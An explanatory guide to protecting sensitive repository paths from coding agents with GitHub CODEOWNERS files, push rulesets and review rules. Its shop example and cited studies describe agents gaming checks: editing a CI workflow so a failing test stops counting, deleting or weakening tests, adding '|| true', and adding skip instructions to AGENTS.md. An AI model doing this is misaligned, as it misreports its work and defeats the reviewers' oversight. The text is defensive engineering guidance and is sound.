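# Protecting sensitive code from coding agents with CODEOWNERS files and path rules

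## How path rules control what an agent can change

A path rule applies a condition to files based on their location. Every file in a software project has a path, such as `auth/session.py`, which gives the file's folders and name. A team can configure the site that hosts its code to require a particular person's approval for any change under `auth/`, or to reject any such change. Big projects used such rules well before AI systems wrote code, mostly so that someone who understood a change would see it.

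Path rules now also limit what a coding agent can change without a human's consent. A coding agent is an AI system that takes a task in plain language, edits files in the project and proposes the result, with little or no human typing. Earlier assistants completed a line or a function while a developer worked. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes the newer systems as working across several files, running the tests and submitting the finished change.

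A protected path is a file or folder with a stricter rule than the rest of the project. Login code, payment code and deployment settings are typical candidates. The rule depends only on where a file is, not on what the change does, so it applies to a spelling correction in `auth/session.py` but not to a dangerous edit in an unprotected folder.

### One change, from task to production

Suppose an online shop shows customers a blank page instead of the login form when their login has expired. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug.

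The shop keeps its code in a repository on GitHub, a code-hosting platform. A repository contains a project's files and the history of changes to them. It can hold several versions of the project, called branches, and customers use the version on the `main` branch. The agent copies the repository and starts a new branch in the copy, leaving `main` unchanged, then looks for the cause of the blank page.

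The agent finds two causes. A page template in `web/` doesn't handle expired sessions, and a function in `auth/session.py` returns the wrong value when a session expires. The agent edits both files. The tests then fail because of a slow test unrelated to the bug, and the agent edits a third file, `.github/workflows/test.yml`, so that a failure in that test no longer counts. The developer mentioned none of these files, but the agent edited each one because the task seemed to require it.

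Next the agent records the three edits as a commit, a saved set of changes with an author, a date and a message. A push then sends the commit from the agent's own copy to GitHub, where colleagues can see the new branch. In many projects a push also starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change.

The agent then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring its branch into `main`. GitHub shows the changes line by line on the pull request's page, where people can discuss them. If a coding agent wrote the changes, this is an agent pull request, whichever account opened it. A colleague reviews the changes and comments, requests further work or approves them. Someone with permission then merges the pull request, which adds the agent's commit to `main`. At this shop, a merge into `main` starts a deployment, so customers are using the new code a few minutes later.

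### Where a rule can act

A path rule can act on a change before the agent writes the file, when the commit is pushed, or when someone tries to merge the pull request.

The earliest control is in the software around the agent. The program that carries out the agent's edits can check each path against a list and refuse to write to `auth/`, or the developer can run the agent in an environment where that folder is read-only. The agent gets an error at once and can look for another fix, or report that the right fix is in a folder it can't change. But these limits apply only to one agent in one set-up, so a colleague who uses a different tool or different settings works without them. Even within that set-up, a list that restricts the agent's editing tool may not stop a shell command from writing to the same file. An instruction to the agent to stay out of `auth/` is weaker still, because no software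 enforces it.

When an agent pushes its commits, the platform can enforce path rules whichever tool the agent used. On GitHub, a team can set up a push ruleset, a group of rules in the platform's settings that rejects a push to any branch if its commits touch a restricted path. The whole push fails, including changes to unrestricted files. The agent keeps its work in its own copy, but colleagues can't see it on GitHub, and the agent can't open a pull request for it until it removes the restricted file from its commits. The same rules apply to human developers, except for users, teams and apps on the ruleset's bypass list.

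Most path rules apply at the merge. By then the proposed change is complete and people have a place to review it, so a rule can allow a file to change only if a particular person approves. Rules at the two earlier points can't do this, because there is nothing yet for a reviewer to approve.

A rule at the merge keeps an agent's edit out of `main`, but for some files that is too late. If the shop tests every push, an agent's edit to `test.yml` runs as soon as it is pushed, before anyone reviews it, because GitHub uses the version of the workflow on the pushed branch. The run may also have access to passwords that the repository stores for its workflows.

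### Asking, requiring and refusing

A CODEOWNERS file is a text file in the repository that maps path patterns to the people or teams responsible for them, called code owners. On its own, the file only triggers review requests. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, the platform automatically requests a review from the owners when someone opens a pull request that modifies their code. An owner can ignore the request, and unless another rule prevents it, anyone with permission to merge can do so without a response.

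GitHub doesn't request a review from code owners for a draft, which is a pull request that its author has marked as unfinished, until someone marks it ready. An agent that opens its pull requests as drafts can therefore make many edits to login code before GitHub alerts that code's owners.

To require approval from code owners, someone with admin rights to the repository has to turn on a separate setting for the branch. GitHub then blocks the merge until a code owner approves. If a line in the CODEOWNERS file names several owners, approval from any one of them is enough. For example, if a team lists two security engineers for `auth/`, either one can approve a change without the other.

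The requirement applies to every owned file in the pull request. If the shop's identity team owns `auth/` and its infrastructure team owns `.github/`, the agent's change needs approval from both teams before it can merge. A delay by either team holds up the whole pull request, including the template fix that doesn't concern either team.

A rule can also refuse a change outright, so that no approval lets it through. A CODEOWNERS file can't do this. The team needs a block in the agent's environment, a push ruleset, or an automatic check at merge time that fails whenever certain files change. These rules also block legitimate edits, so when a protected file needs one, someone on the bypass list has to make it or an administrator has to relax the rule.

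The shop could reasonably use a different effect for each of the three files. Suppose it sets no special rule for `web/`, requires the identity team's approval for changes to `auth/`, and rejects any push that touches `.github/workflows/` unless it comes from the infrastructure team. The agent's first push fails because it includes the workflow edit. The agent removes that edit and pushes again, and the second push succeeds. The identity team is asked to review `auth/session.py`, and the branch can't merge until the team approves. The slow test still fails in CI, where the failure is visible on the pull request, and a person has to decide what to do about it.

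Suppose the shop had instead only written a CODEOWNERS file, with the identity team owning `auth/` and the infrastructure team owning `.github/`. The first push would have gone through with all three edits. GitHub would have requested a review from both teams, but the developer could have merged the pull request before either team reviewed it.

### Where code-owner files came from, and what they assumed

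GitHub introduced code owners in July 2017. *Introducing code owners* (2017) notes that it isn't always clear who should review a file, even with the reviewer suggestions GitHub already offered. With the new CODEOWNERS file, GitHub could automatically request reviews from a file's owners. Projects that wanted stricter control could also block a merge until an owner of each owned file had left a review. Requesting a review and requiring one were separate features from the start, and the design included no way to refuse a change outright.

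GitHub credits the OWNERS files of Chromium, the open-source browser project on which Google builds Chrome, as the inspiration for CODEOWNERS. An OWNERS file sits in a folder and lists the people who can approve changes there. The Linux kernel has long kept a single large MAINTAINERS file that lists who looks after each part of the kernel. Contributors use it to find out where to send a change, but the file can't block one.

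All of these files help an author find the right reviewer. They do much less to establish whether the author should be changing that code, but this was seldom a pressing question with human authors. *CODEOWNERS for the Fleet*, an essay on the personal blog tianpan.co, states the assumption that "the author of a diff knows whose turf they're on" (a diff is the line-by-line difference between two versions). An engineer who changes billing code usually belongs to the billing team and intends the change. If the work extends into another team's folders, the engineer messages that team first. Most pull requests then match one or two lines of the CODEOWNERS file and go to reviewers who are expecting them.

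An agent starts from a task, which rarely specifies who owns the code involved. In the essay's example, an agent told to replace every outdated logging call does so across four hundred directories in an afternoon, sending review requests to forty teams that had no warning. According to the essay, the old understanding between code authors and owners no longer holds when agents make the changes.

That claim is too strong for the ordinary agent change, at least on the available figures. The essay doesn't compare how many owners are involved in agents' changes and in humans' changes. The nearest measurement comes from GitHub's yearly statistics, as reported in *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026) on the Japanese technology site @IT. About 87% of the pull requests that agents started changed more than one file, against 79% of those in which GitHub detected no agent. The difference is consistent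 with the essay's argument, but it isn't large. It is also weak evidence about ownership, since one team can own all the files in a pull request.

The stronger part of the argument applies even when an agent changes few files. The shop's agent changed only three, but two of them belonged to teams that the developer never thought of involving. A human from the web team would probably have hesitated before rewriting the session check and known that the slow test belonged to another team. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* describes a coding agent as a contributor with no knowledge of a team's past incidents or of operating constraints that aren't written in the repository. It also warns that when tests fail, some agents delete the tests, skip a checking step or add `|| true` to a test command, which makes a failed command count as a success. The post doesn't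 report how often this happens.

An owner's approval serves a different purpose when an agent writes the change. The owner may be the first person who knows the code to see the change, rather than giving a second look to work by a teammate who already knew the code.

### How much of GitHub's traffic this concerns

More than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. The September count was 110 million, about six times the March figure. These figures come from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on its own activity, as relayed by EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's* (2026). A developer may have rewritten much of an agent's draft before the merge, so the figures don't measure how many changes agents wrote in full.

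The percentage describes the whole platform, and a company with an old codebase may see a quite different figure. GitHub's activity totals generally cover both private and public repositories, and much of the recent activity is in new projects. @IT reports that repositories new to the platform produced about 55% of all commits since June. Many of those repositories presumably have one developer and no code owners.

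GitHub writes that more than one in five code reviews on the platform involve an agent, and the tianpan.co essay repeats the figure to support its case about agents as authors. The figure appears to come from GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, where it is the share of reviews that Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, carries out. It counts agents as reviewers and doesn't measure how many of the reviewed changes came from an agent.

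The share of agent pull requests that get merged may be the more relevant statistic for path rules. According to @IT, 83% of pull requests with agent involvement in February merged within two weeks, slightly below the roughly 86% for the rest. By September, the agent rate had risen to 90%, while the rate for the rest had not changed. Better agents, easier tasks or reviewers who approve more readily could explain the rise, and merge rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

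## Choosing which paths to protect and how strictly

The shop's rules cover two folders that one agent happened to edit. To write rules for a whole repository, a team has to choose the paths before the edits arrive, and each path it adds takes up somebody's time. The team is less likely to miss something if it starts from the damage an edit could do than if it scrolls through the folder tree for important-sounding names.

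### Making the list

A team can start by listing the events that would be hard to put right. For the shop, these might be a customer reading another customer's orders, a double charge on a card, the loss of the orders table, or a stolen password. It can then look for the files where a small edit could cause each event.

This search tends to miss files that run in the background, because few people think of them as part of the product. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, suggests checking whether a file executes automatically during build, installation, testing or deployment. This test adds entries such as a `Makefile` or the `scripts` section of `package.json`, which can contain commands that run whenever someone installs the project's packages.

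Past incidents also help identify files to protect. If the team has made three emergency fixes to `lib/currency.py` in a year, that file belongs on the list, even if its name doesn't sound sensitive.

Finally, count how often each candidate changes. This command counts the changes to `auth/` that reached `main` in the last twelve weeks:

```
git log --first-parent --since="12 weeks ago" --oneline main -- auth/ | wc -l
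```

If the team merges each pull request as a single commit or with a merge commit, the result is the number of pull requests that changed the folder. Protecting a folder that changes twice a month adds little review work, but one that changes ten times a day would need so many reviews that the team may have to split it first.

### What an unwanted edit could do

Build and deployment workflows often have access to stored passwords, and a bad edit could send one to an outside server. A more likely accident is the one at the shop, where the agent changed the workflow so that a failing test no longer counted. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call this a circular verification failure. The pull request has changed the workflow that checks it, so a passing check is no longer independent evidence that the code works.

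In login and permission code, the typical bad edit drops a check. Suppose an agent tidies the function that decides who can view an order, and loses the line that compares the order's customer with the logged-in user. Customers can still see their own orders, so the tests pass unless one of them tries to open another customer's order. Similarly, in payment code, an agent that adds a retry after a timeout may charge people twice if the first payment went through.

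A database migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for instance by adding a column. It normally runs once, against live data. If an agent renames a column by deleting it and creating a new one, the tests pass on an empty test database, but deploying the migration deletes the column's data. Reverting the commit does not bring the data back. Infrastructure definitions are similarly risky. Tools such as Terraform read these files to create servers, databases and network rules, and one changed line can open private storage to the internet or replace a database that the team meant to keep.

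A dependency manifest lists the outside packages that a project uses, and a lockfile records their exact versions. OWASP warns that coding assistants sometimes suggest packages that don't exist, and that attackers register the invented names. A more ordinary mistake is choosing an old version with a known security hole. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) found that 2.46% of 37,574 dependencies that agents added or updated had a publicly known vulnerability at the time, compared with 1.64% of 40,110 for humans. A fixed version existed for about 87% of the agents' vulnerable choices. The comparison is loose because the humans may have had different tasks. Tests seldom reveal these mistakes, because the vulnerable version works, but a scanner that checks versions against a list of known vulnerabilities will find them more easily than a person.

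Tests matter because people rely on them when they decide how closely to review everything else. According to OWASP, agents may delete a failing test, weaken what it checks, replace the code under test with a stand-in, or write a test that expects the faulty behaviour. They can make the same kinds of edits to grading scripts, which score the output of a program or an AI model. But most changes to tests are welcome, and a path rule can't distinguish a new test from a deleted one. One solution is to keep grading scripts in a protected folder, along with a small set of acceptance tests that check the behaviour customers depend on. CI can then flag deletions in the remaining tests.

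The CODEOWNERS file should be on the list of protected paths because approval rules depend on it. An agent might delete the line for `auth/` to silence a warning about a team that no longer exists. Once that edit merges, the folder has no owner, so changes to it no longer need an owner's approval.

### Files that instruct the agents

Many repositories now contain files written for agents, such as `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` or `.github/copilot-instructions.md`. These files describe the project's conventions and its build and test commands, and an agent typically reads them at the start of each task.

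One bad line in an agent instruction file can therefore affect every later task. An agent that has struggled with the shop's slow test might add "skip the session tests, they are unreliable" to `AGENTS.md`. Other agents would then skip those tests when they change login code. An outsider could also slip an instruction into a contribution that looks harmless. Reverting the line wouldn't remove the code that agents wrote while following it. OWASP advises teams to review these files as strictly as CI pipelines, and not to let an agent change its own instructions without a developer's explicit approval.

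Protecting agent instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` adds little review work. *Context Engineering for AI Agents in Open-Source Software* (2025) traced the history of 155 `AGENTS.md` files and found that half had never changed and another 23% had changed once. According to the summary in *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), however, a larger study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues followed 2,303 such files and found frequent small additions. Even so, a few text files are unlikely to produce many reviews compared with a folder of application code.

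Agent instruction files such as AGENTS.md seem to get little scrutiny. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) collected 383 pull requests that touched 100 instruction files. Only 17 contained enough relevant discussion to analyse, and only two of those discussed problems with the configuration. Some reviewers may have read the changes without commenting, but these figures give no evidence that teams review the files as carefully as CI pipelines.

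### Four levels of strictness

In most cases, you can decide whether to protect a path, and how strictly, by asking whether reverting a bad change would repair the damage, how many users, teams or later changes a mistake would reach, and whether an automatic test would fail before the merge.

Most files need no special rule. If a page template breaks, a test or a colleague will probably notice, and a revert fixes it within minutes. These files still get whatever review the team gives every change, which may be very little. zmNinjaNg's *Agent development model* describes an app for security cameras whose single maintainer directs agents and mostly doesn't read their changes line by line. In eight months the project took in 2,313 commits and reverted fourteen, though that count leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or that a later commit fixed. The maintainer still reviews some areas deliberately.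 AWS suggests that automatic checks might be enough for many low-risk paths, with a human checkpoint for riskier changes.

Owner approval suits files where a revert would repair the damage from a mistake, but tests would probably miss it or it would affect other teams. Acceptance tests, dependency manifests and widely used libraries are good candidates.

Changes to a path should need several approvals from a named team if tests would probably miss a mistake there and a revert wouldn't repair the damage. Login code, payments, migrations and infrastructure definitions usually qualify. GitHub's required reviewer rule can enforce these approvals for particular paths. A second approval adds less protection than it seems to if each reviewer assumes the other read the change closely.

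The strictest level is to block all agent changes, usually with a push restriction. This makes sense for workflow files that run on push, because they run before anyone approves the merge, and for the CODEOWNERS file, because an edit there can switch off the other protections. OWASP asks only for explicit human review of workflow changes, which could reasonably be enough for a team whose workflows have no access to passwords. Changes to instruction files can require owner approval if a developer watches the agent work, or be blocked completely if agents run unattended.

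### Which files agents actually change

Most of the evidence comes from AIDev, a public collection of agent pull requests on GitHub. Researchers mainly use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. The subset ends in the third quarter of 2025, so it covers older agents than teams use now.

Agent pull requests mostly change application code. Soualhi and Suleiman classified the files in 21,855 merged agent pull requests from June and July 2025, taken from a later version of AIDev. About 63% changed application code but not infrastructure, which in their classification includes CI workflows. Another 28% changed neither, and consisted mostly of documentation, tests and lockfiles. About 9% changed infrastructure, and half of those also changed application code. The sample lacks nearly all of Claude Code's pull requests because their file lists were missing.

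Agents don't seem to do much more configuration work than people. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), build, CI and maintenance tasks made up 20.7% of agent pull requests and 21.2% of human ones. But 39.9% of 213 agent pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of human ones. A developer who asks an agent for one thing may therefore get a pull request that also changes files in a protected path for another reason.

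Three studies report how often changes to sensitive files are merged. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) covers CI and deployment settings. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers security-related work, found by keyword search and checked by hand. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) counts new dependencies in four language groups.

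| Agent pull requests that | Sample | Share of sample | Merged | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| change CI or deployment settings (Ghaleb) | 33,580 | 7.1% | 67.8% | 71.8% of the rest |
| concern security (Siddiq and colleagues) | 33,596 | 3.85% | 61.5% of those closed | 77.3% of the rest |
| add a dependency (Twist and Zhang) | 26,760 | 1.3% | 57.4% | 72.5% of the whole sample |

Most of the difference in the table comes from security-related pull requests being bigger, so the table doesn't show that reviewers are already stricter with sensitive changes. Siddiq and colleagues used the length of a pull request's description as a measure of its size. Among pull requests with short and medium descriptions, security-related changes merged about as often as others, at roughly 86% against 84%. They merged less often only among pull requests with the longest descriptions, at 53% against 60%.

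Ghaleb also found that CI runs succeeded 75.6% of the time when the agent had changed the workflow and 74.9% when it hadn't, and concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. The success rates don't fully support that conclusion, because the edited workflow determines what counts as success, as it did at the shop.

Singla and colleagues' percentages imply about 24,000 added dependencies in AIDev's agent pull requests, but Twist and Zhang count 2,128. Twist and Zhang cover fewer languages, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a tenfold difference. A team is better off counting how often its own manifest changes than relying on either figure.

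Soualhi and Suleiman examined agent pull requests that changed both application code and infrastructure. In their first dataset, 43% of 687 merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author. In the second, 56% of 80 did, compared with 19% of 79 similar human pull requests. The unreviewed ones typically merged in about half an hour. Requiring approval for changes to the infrastructure files would have held them up until someone responded. That delay could have been long, since the agent pull requests that people did review took a median of about 50 hours to merge in the first dataset and 16 in the second.

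### What the choices cost in a repository of 2,000 files

Suppose the shop's repository has 2,000 files and receives 100 pull requests a week from agents and people. The figures below are assumptions, except for the seven workflow changes, which are based on Ghaleb's rate. The pull request counts add up to more than 100 because one pull request can appear in several rows.

| Path | Files | Pull requests a week | Level | Expert work a week |
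|---|---|---|---|---|
| `.github/workflows/` | 12 | 7 | no agent change | up to 7 edits by hand |
| CODEOWNERS and instruction files | 4 | 1 | no agent change | up to 1 edit by hand |
| `auth/` | 60 | 5 | two approvals | 10 approvals |
| `payments/` | 80 | 4 | two approvals | 8 approvals |
| `migrations/` | 150 | 4 | two approvals | 8 approvals |
| `infra/` | 70 | 3 | two approvals | 6 approvals |
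| manifest and lockfiles | 4 | 12 | owner approval | 12 approvals |
| `tests/acceptance/` | 40 | 4 | owner approval | 4 approvals |
| other tests | 460 | 52 | no special rule | none |
| everything else | 1,120 | 80 | no special rule | none |

Pull requests touch the six paths that need approval 32 times a week. If six pull requests touch two of these paths each, 26 separate pull requests go to an expert. They need 48 approvals, which take sixteen hours at twenty minutes each.

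The number of protected files is a poor guide to how much review work they create. Four dependency files account for more pull requests than the 150 files in `migrations/`. Suppose the shop lets a vulnerability scanner check dependency changes instead, and three of those twelve pull requests still need an expert for another reason. The weekly total falls from 26 pull requests to 17, and the work falls to twelve hours. But the shop would lose the owner's judgement on whether it needs a new package, which a scanner can't supply.

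Protecting every test, by contrast, would add many reviews. If twelve of the 52 pull requests in that row already go to an expert, the rule would add 40, bringing the total sent to experts to 66. That number would probably grow, since *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) found that agent pull requests increasingly include tests. Naming an owner for every file would send all 100 pull requests to a reviewer.

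Requiring one approval instead of two on the four strictest folders cuts the approvals from 48 to 32, but just as many pull requests have to wait. The extra work from blocking paths is harder to estimate. Some of the seven workflow edits will be unrequested, and the agent can drop those, but the infrastructure team has to write the rest.

If agents double the number of pull requests and the mix stays the same, the original rules will require 96 approvals a week, which will take 32 hours. The shop would then need more reviewers or a shorter list of protected paths.

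### Risky changes outside the protected folders

The main objection to path rules is that an edit's location is only a rough guide to what the edit can break, however carefully a team sets the protection levels. For example, an edit to a shared helper function can break code in any path that calls it.

Suppose `auth/session.py` decides whether a login has expired by calling `is_past()`, a function in `lib/timeutil.py`. The order page also calls it, and crashes when an order has no delivery date. A developer asks an agent to fix the crash, and the agent makes `is_past()` return `False` when the date is missing. The order page now works. But some old sessions have no expiry date either. They used to cause an error that forced the customer to log in again, and now they never expire. The pull request doesn't touch `auth/`, so GitHub doesn't ask the identity team to review it.

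The AIDev studies don't measure how often this happens, but Siddiq and colleagues found that agents frequently added or extended login and permission features as part of a broader feature, without presenting the pull request as a security change. This is partly an argument for path rules, since a rule on `auth/` applies regardless of the pull request's title. But the rule helps only if the permission code is in `auth/`, and a new feature may keep its own checks in its own folder.

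Moving sensitive code into one directory deals with that case. The shop could put its permission checks in `auth/` and have the order pages call them. It could also give `auth/` its own version of `is_past()`, so that a fix for the order page no longer affects logins. This requires some duplication and refactoring, and code used by many parts of the product will often have to stay shared.

Files that call protected code may need protection too. If `orders/views.py` calls `require_login()` before it shows an order, deleting that call exposes the page without any change to `auth/`. A text search finds such callers quickly, but many projects have hundreds, and protecting them all would bring back the review load that the team was trying to avoid. Protecting only the few that expose customer data or move money is more practical.

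Protected tests are probably the best defence against the `is_past()` mistake. An acceptance test that tries to use a session without an expiry date would fail after the agent's edit, no matter where in the code the edit was. The agent couldn't merge a change to that test without an owner's approval. This protection depends on someone having thought to test a session without an expiry date.

Content-based checks look at the changed lines as well as the path. *CODEOWNERS-Aware Escalation for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a post on a personal blog, proposes a risk score that CI calculates for each pull request. Each top-level folder changed adds one point. Each file adds three points if it is in a critical folder, three if it has no owner, and two if a summary of its changes contains a word such as "token" or "secret". A score of four adds an extra reviewer, and a score of seven adds a central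 team such as security. The weights are illustrative, and the post reports no test of them.

The edit to `is_past()` would score one point if `lib/` has an owner, and it would not get an extra review. If `lib/` has no owner, the edit would score four, but so would any other change to an unowned file in a folder, including a spelling correction. In a repository where most files have no owner, most pull requests would go to an extra reviewer.

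A narrower check is easier to get right. The shop's CI could hold any pull request that removes a call to `require_login()`, in any folder, until the identity team reviews it. That would catch the deleted line in `orders/views.py` but not the edit to `is_past()`, which removes no such call.

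## Writing a CODEOWNERS file that requires the right reviewer

Once a team has decided which folders need an expert's approval, it can name those experts in a CODEOWNERS file. Most mistakes come from overlapping patterns, because GitHub uses only one matching line for each changed file, and that line may not name the reviewer the team intended.

### How GitHub finds the owners of a file

Suppose an agent opens a pull request to merge a change to `auth/session.py` into `main`. GitHub reads the CODEOWNERS file from the pull request's base branch, here `main`, regardless of what the agent's branch contains. It looks in the `.github/` folder first, then in the repository's top folder, then in `docs/`, and uses only the first file it finds. If someone adds a file in `.github/` and leaves an older one in the top folder, GitHub ignores the older one.

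Each branch has its own copy of the CODEOWNERS file, so a release branch created last year may still list last year's owners. An outside contributor usually works in a fork, a separate copy of the repository on GitHub. When a pull request from a fork would merge into the shop's repository, GitHub uses the shop's file.

GitHub then compares the path with the patterns. They follow most of the rules of `.gitignore`, the file that lists what Git should leave out of a repository. A few characters make a large difference:

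| Pattern | Covers | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| `/auth/` | everything in the top-level `auth` folder, at any depth | `web/auth/form.js` |
| `auth/` | everything in any folder called `auth`, including `web/auth/form.js` | `lib/auth.py` |
| `auth/*` | `auth/session.py` | `auth/oauth/google.py` |
| `*.sql` | every file in the repository that ends in `.sql` | `migrations/0042.py` |

The pattern `auth/*` is risky because it doesn't match files in subfolders. If an agent splits a long `session.py` into several files under `auth/sessions/`, the new files won't match. `/auth/`, which includes subfolders, is the better choice for a protected folder.

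If several patterns match a file, GitHub takes the owners from the last matching line, even if an earlier pattern is more specific. The pattern `*` matches every file, so its line belongs at the top, as a default for files that no later line covers. At the bottom, it would override every line above it. The shop decided that most of its files need no owner, so it can leave this line out.

A line can also have a pattern and no owner, which removes ownership from the files it matches:

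```
/auth/                @shop/identity
/auth/translations/
```

Here the identity team owns the login code but not its translated messages, so anyone with write access can approve a change to a translation. Listing a path without an owner is the only way to make an exception on GitHub, since a CODEOWNERS file doesn't support the exclamation mark that means "except" in `.gitignore`. An agent that knows the `.gitignore` rules could easily write `!/auth/translations/`, which doesn't work. Character ranges in square brackets don't work either.

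Removing a dissolved team from the file can also leave code without an owner. Suppose the `/auth/` line names the identity team, and a later line gives `/auth/tokens/` to a security team that the company then dissolves. Deleting the whole later line returns the folder to the identity team, but deleting only the security team's name leaves a line that gives the folder no owner.

### Limits on names, size and drafts

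Paths are case sensitive. A line for `/Auth/` doesn't protect `auth/`, even if a developer's Mac treats the two names as the same folder.

Code owners need write access to the repository. A team must be granted that access itself, even if all its members already have it through another team. The team must also be visible and belong to the GitHub organisation that holds the repository's teams, because GitHub doesn't support enterprise-level teams as code owners. GitHub doesn't assign owners that fail to meet these conditions.

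If two owners share a pattern, their names have to be on the same line. If the pattern is on two lines with one name each, only the second name takes effect.

The CODEOWNERS file must be smaller than 3 MB. GitHub doesn't load a larger one, so nobody named in it gets a review request. At sixty characters a line, that is about 50,000 lines, more than anyone would write by hand. A script that generates one line for every file in a very large repository could reach the limit, but folder patterns would usually shorten the file.

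Draft pull requests don't trigger review requests, but GitHub (2022) added a preview of the code owners who will be asked to review. The preview appears when someone creates a pull request or pushes to a draft. A developer who sees an unexpected team there can ask the agent why it changed that team's code before anyone starts a review.

### When two teams should see the same file

The last-match rule causes trouble when one team owns a folder and another owns a file type. Consider a hotel booking site that keeps its login code in `src/auth/` and has this CODEOWNERS file:

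```
*            @hotel/dev
/src/auth/   @hotel/security
*.sql        @hotel/data
```

Each line makes sense on its own. The developers own the code in general, the security team owns the login code, and the data team owns anything written in SQL, the language of the site's database.

Now a developer asks an agent to let guests stay logged in longer. The agent edits `src/auth/schema.sql`, which defines the table of login sessions, so that a session's expiry date can be empty. All three patterns match this path. The last one is `*.sql`, so GitHub requests a review only from the data team. The security team gets no request, and its approval isn't necessary even if the site requires approval from code owners.

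A data engineer could reasonably approve the edit because the SQL is valid, no existing data disappears, and the change is easy to undo. But a security engineer would probably ask what the login code does with a session that never expires.

The gap is easy to overlook because it closes whenever the agent also edits a file such as `src/auth/login.py`. The last match for that file is `/src/auth/`, so the pull request needs approval from both teams, and the security team also sees the SQL. In the forum thread *CODEOWNER Required Reviews*, a user confused about why GitHub required two reviewers found that the changes matched two patterns with different owners. A team that has seen GitHub request both reviews on earlier pull requests may assume it always will.

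The first repair to try is to swap the last two lines:

```
*            @hotel/dev
*.sql        @hotel/data
/src/auth/   @hotel/security
```

GitHub now asks the security team to review changes to `src/auth/schema.sql`, but no longer asks the data team. If an agent's edit would lock the session table for ten minutes, the data team is most likely to notice, but it won't get a review request. The usual advice to put general patterns first and specific ones last doesn't settle the order here, because neither pattern is more specific than the other. If the site can have only one of the two reviewers, the folder where mistakes do the most damage should come last.

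The obvious next step is to name both teams on one line at the end of the file:

```
/src/auth/schema.sql   @hotel/security @hotel/data
```

GitHub now requests a review from both teams. This is an improvement because either team can point out a problem, but only one of them has to approve. If a data engineer approves first, the pull request can merge before anyone in security has opened it.

Requiring two approvals on every pull request instead of one doesn't fix this. One approval has to come from an owner, but the other can come from anyone with write access, so two data engineers could supply both.

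The site could create a small team of people who understand both databases and login security, and make it the only owner of the file. That works if such people exist and at least one of them is usually available to review. To require both existing teams, the site needs a rule outside the CODEOWNERS file, such as GitHub's required reviewer rule. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) gives a similar example, with a data team for `*.sql` and a security team for authentication files.

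### Requiring the owner's approval

These lines don't block a merge until an administrator makes owner approval mandatory. On GitHub, the administrator creates a ruleset for `main`, adds the rule "Require a pull request before merging", and turns on the option that requires a review from code owners. Without the pull request rule, someone with write access could skip review by pushing straight to `main`.

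These controls depend on the company's plan. Public repositories can use them on GitHub's free plan, but a private repository needs a paid one.

The older way to set this up is a branch protection rule, which has the same option, called "Require review from Code Owners". By default, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a branch protection rule doesn't apply to people with admin permissions. This exemption is riskier with coding agents, because an agent that runs with an administrator's login details may also be able to merge without the owner's approval. The administrator can turn off the exemption or give the agent an account with fewer permissions, which is a good idea anyway. In a ruleset, the exemptions are on the bypass list, where the team can check them.

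Naming teams is better than naming individuals. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, so if a line names only one engineer, nobody can give the required approval when that engineer, or an agent using the engineer's account, opens the pull request.

### Who can approve an agent's pull request

An agent may open pull requests from its own account. The developer who gave it the task then isn't listed as the author, and may be able to approve the work they asked for.

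GitHub has closed this gap for its own agent. Its *Review output from Copilot* explains that if a developer asks Copilot to create a pull request, that developer's approval doesn't count toward the required number, so someone else has to approve it. If a protected path has two owners and one of them gives Copilot the task, the other owner has to approve the pull request.

GitHub may treat other agents differently. If an agent works through a general-purpose bot account, GitHub may have no record of which developer started the task. A security engineer could then ask the agent for a change to `auth/`, approve it as code owner, and merge it without another person seeing it. A team can test this by having a code owner request a harmless edit from the agent and approve it. If the approval counts, requiring two approvals on every pull request would bring in a second person, though it would also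 mean extra reviews everywhere.

Copilot can also review pull requests, and GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a preview in which its approval counts toward the required number. The feature is off by default, and administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. The announcement doesn't mention code owners, so it's unclear whether Copilot's approval could replace an owner's. Even if it can't, Copilot could supply the second of two required approvals, leaving a change to login code with only one human reviewer. The shop can avoid this by excluding its protected paths from those Copilot may approve.

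### When the agent changes the code after approval

An approval normally stays in place if the author pushes more commits. Suppose the identity team approves an agent's change to `auth/session.py`. A web developer then comments that the error message is unclear. In one commit, the agent rewrites the message and simplifies the function that produces it. The identity team hasn't seen the new function, but its approval still counts.

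Any author can change code after a reviewer approves it. Agents make this more likely, because a reviewer's comment can prompt a new commit within minutes and the agent may change more than the comment asked for. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* describes an attacker who waits for the approval and adds dangerous code just before the merge.

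GitHub has two settings for this problem, both under the pull request rule.

The safer option is "Dismiss stale pull request approvals when new commits are pushed". GitHub records the diff when a reviewer approves. If the diff later changes, GitHub cancels the approval, and someone has to approve the new version before it can merge. In the example above, the identity team would have to review the pull request again.

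The drawback is that harmless changes also cancel approvals. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes the comparison as covering the whole diff, so correcting a page template would cancel the identity team's approval even if nothing in `auth/` had changed. Merging a related pull request into `main` can have the same effect if it alters the diff. This is a nuisance with one or two owners, but with ten, each correction may require ten new approvals.

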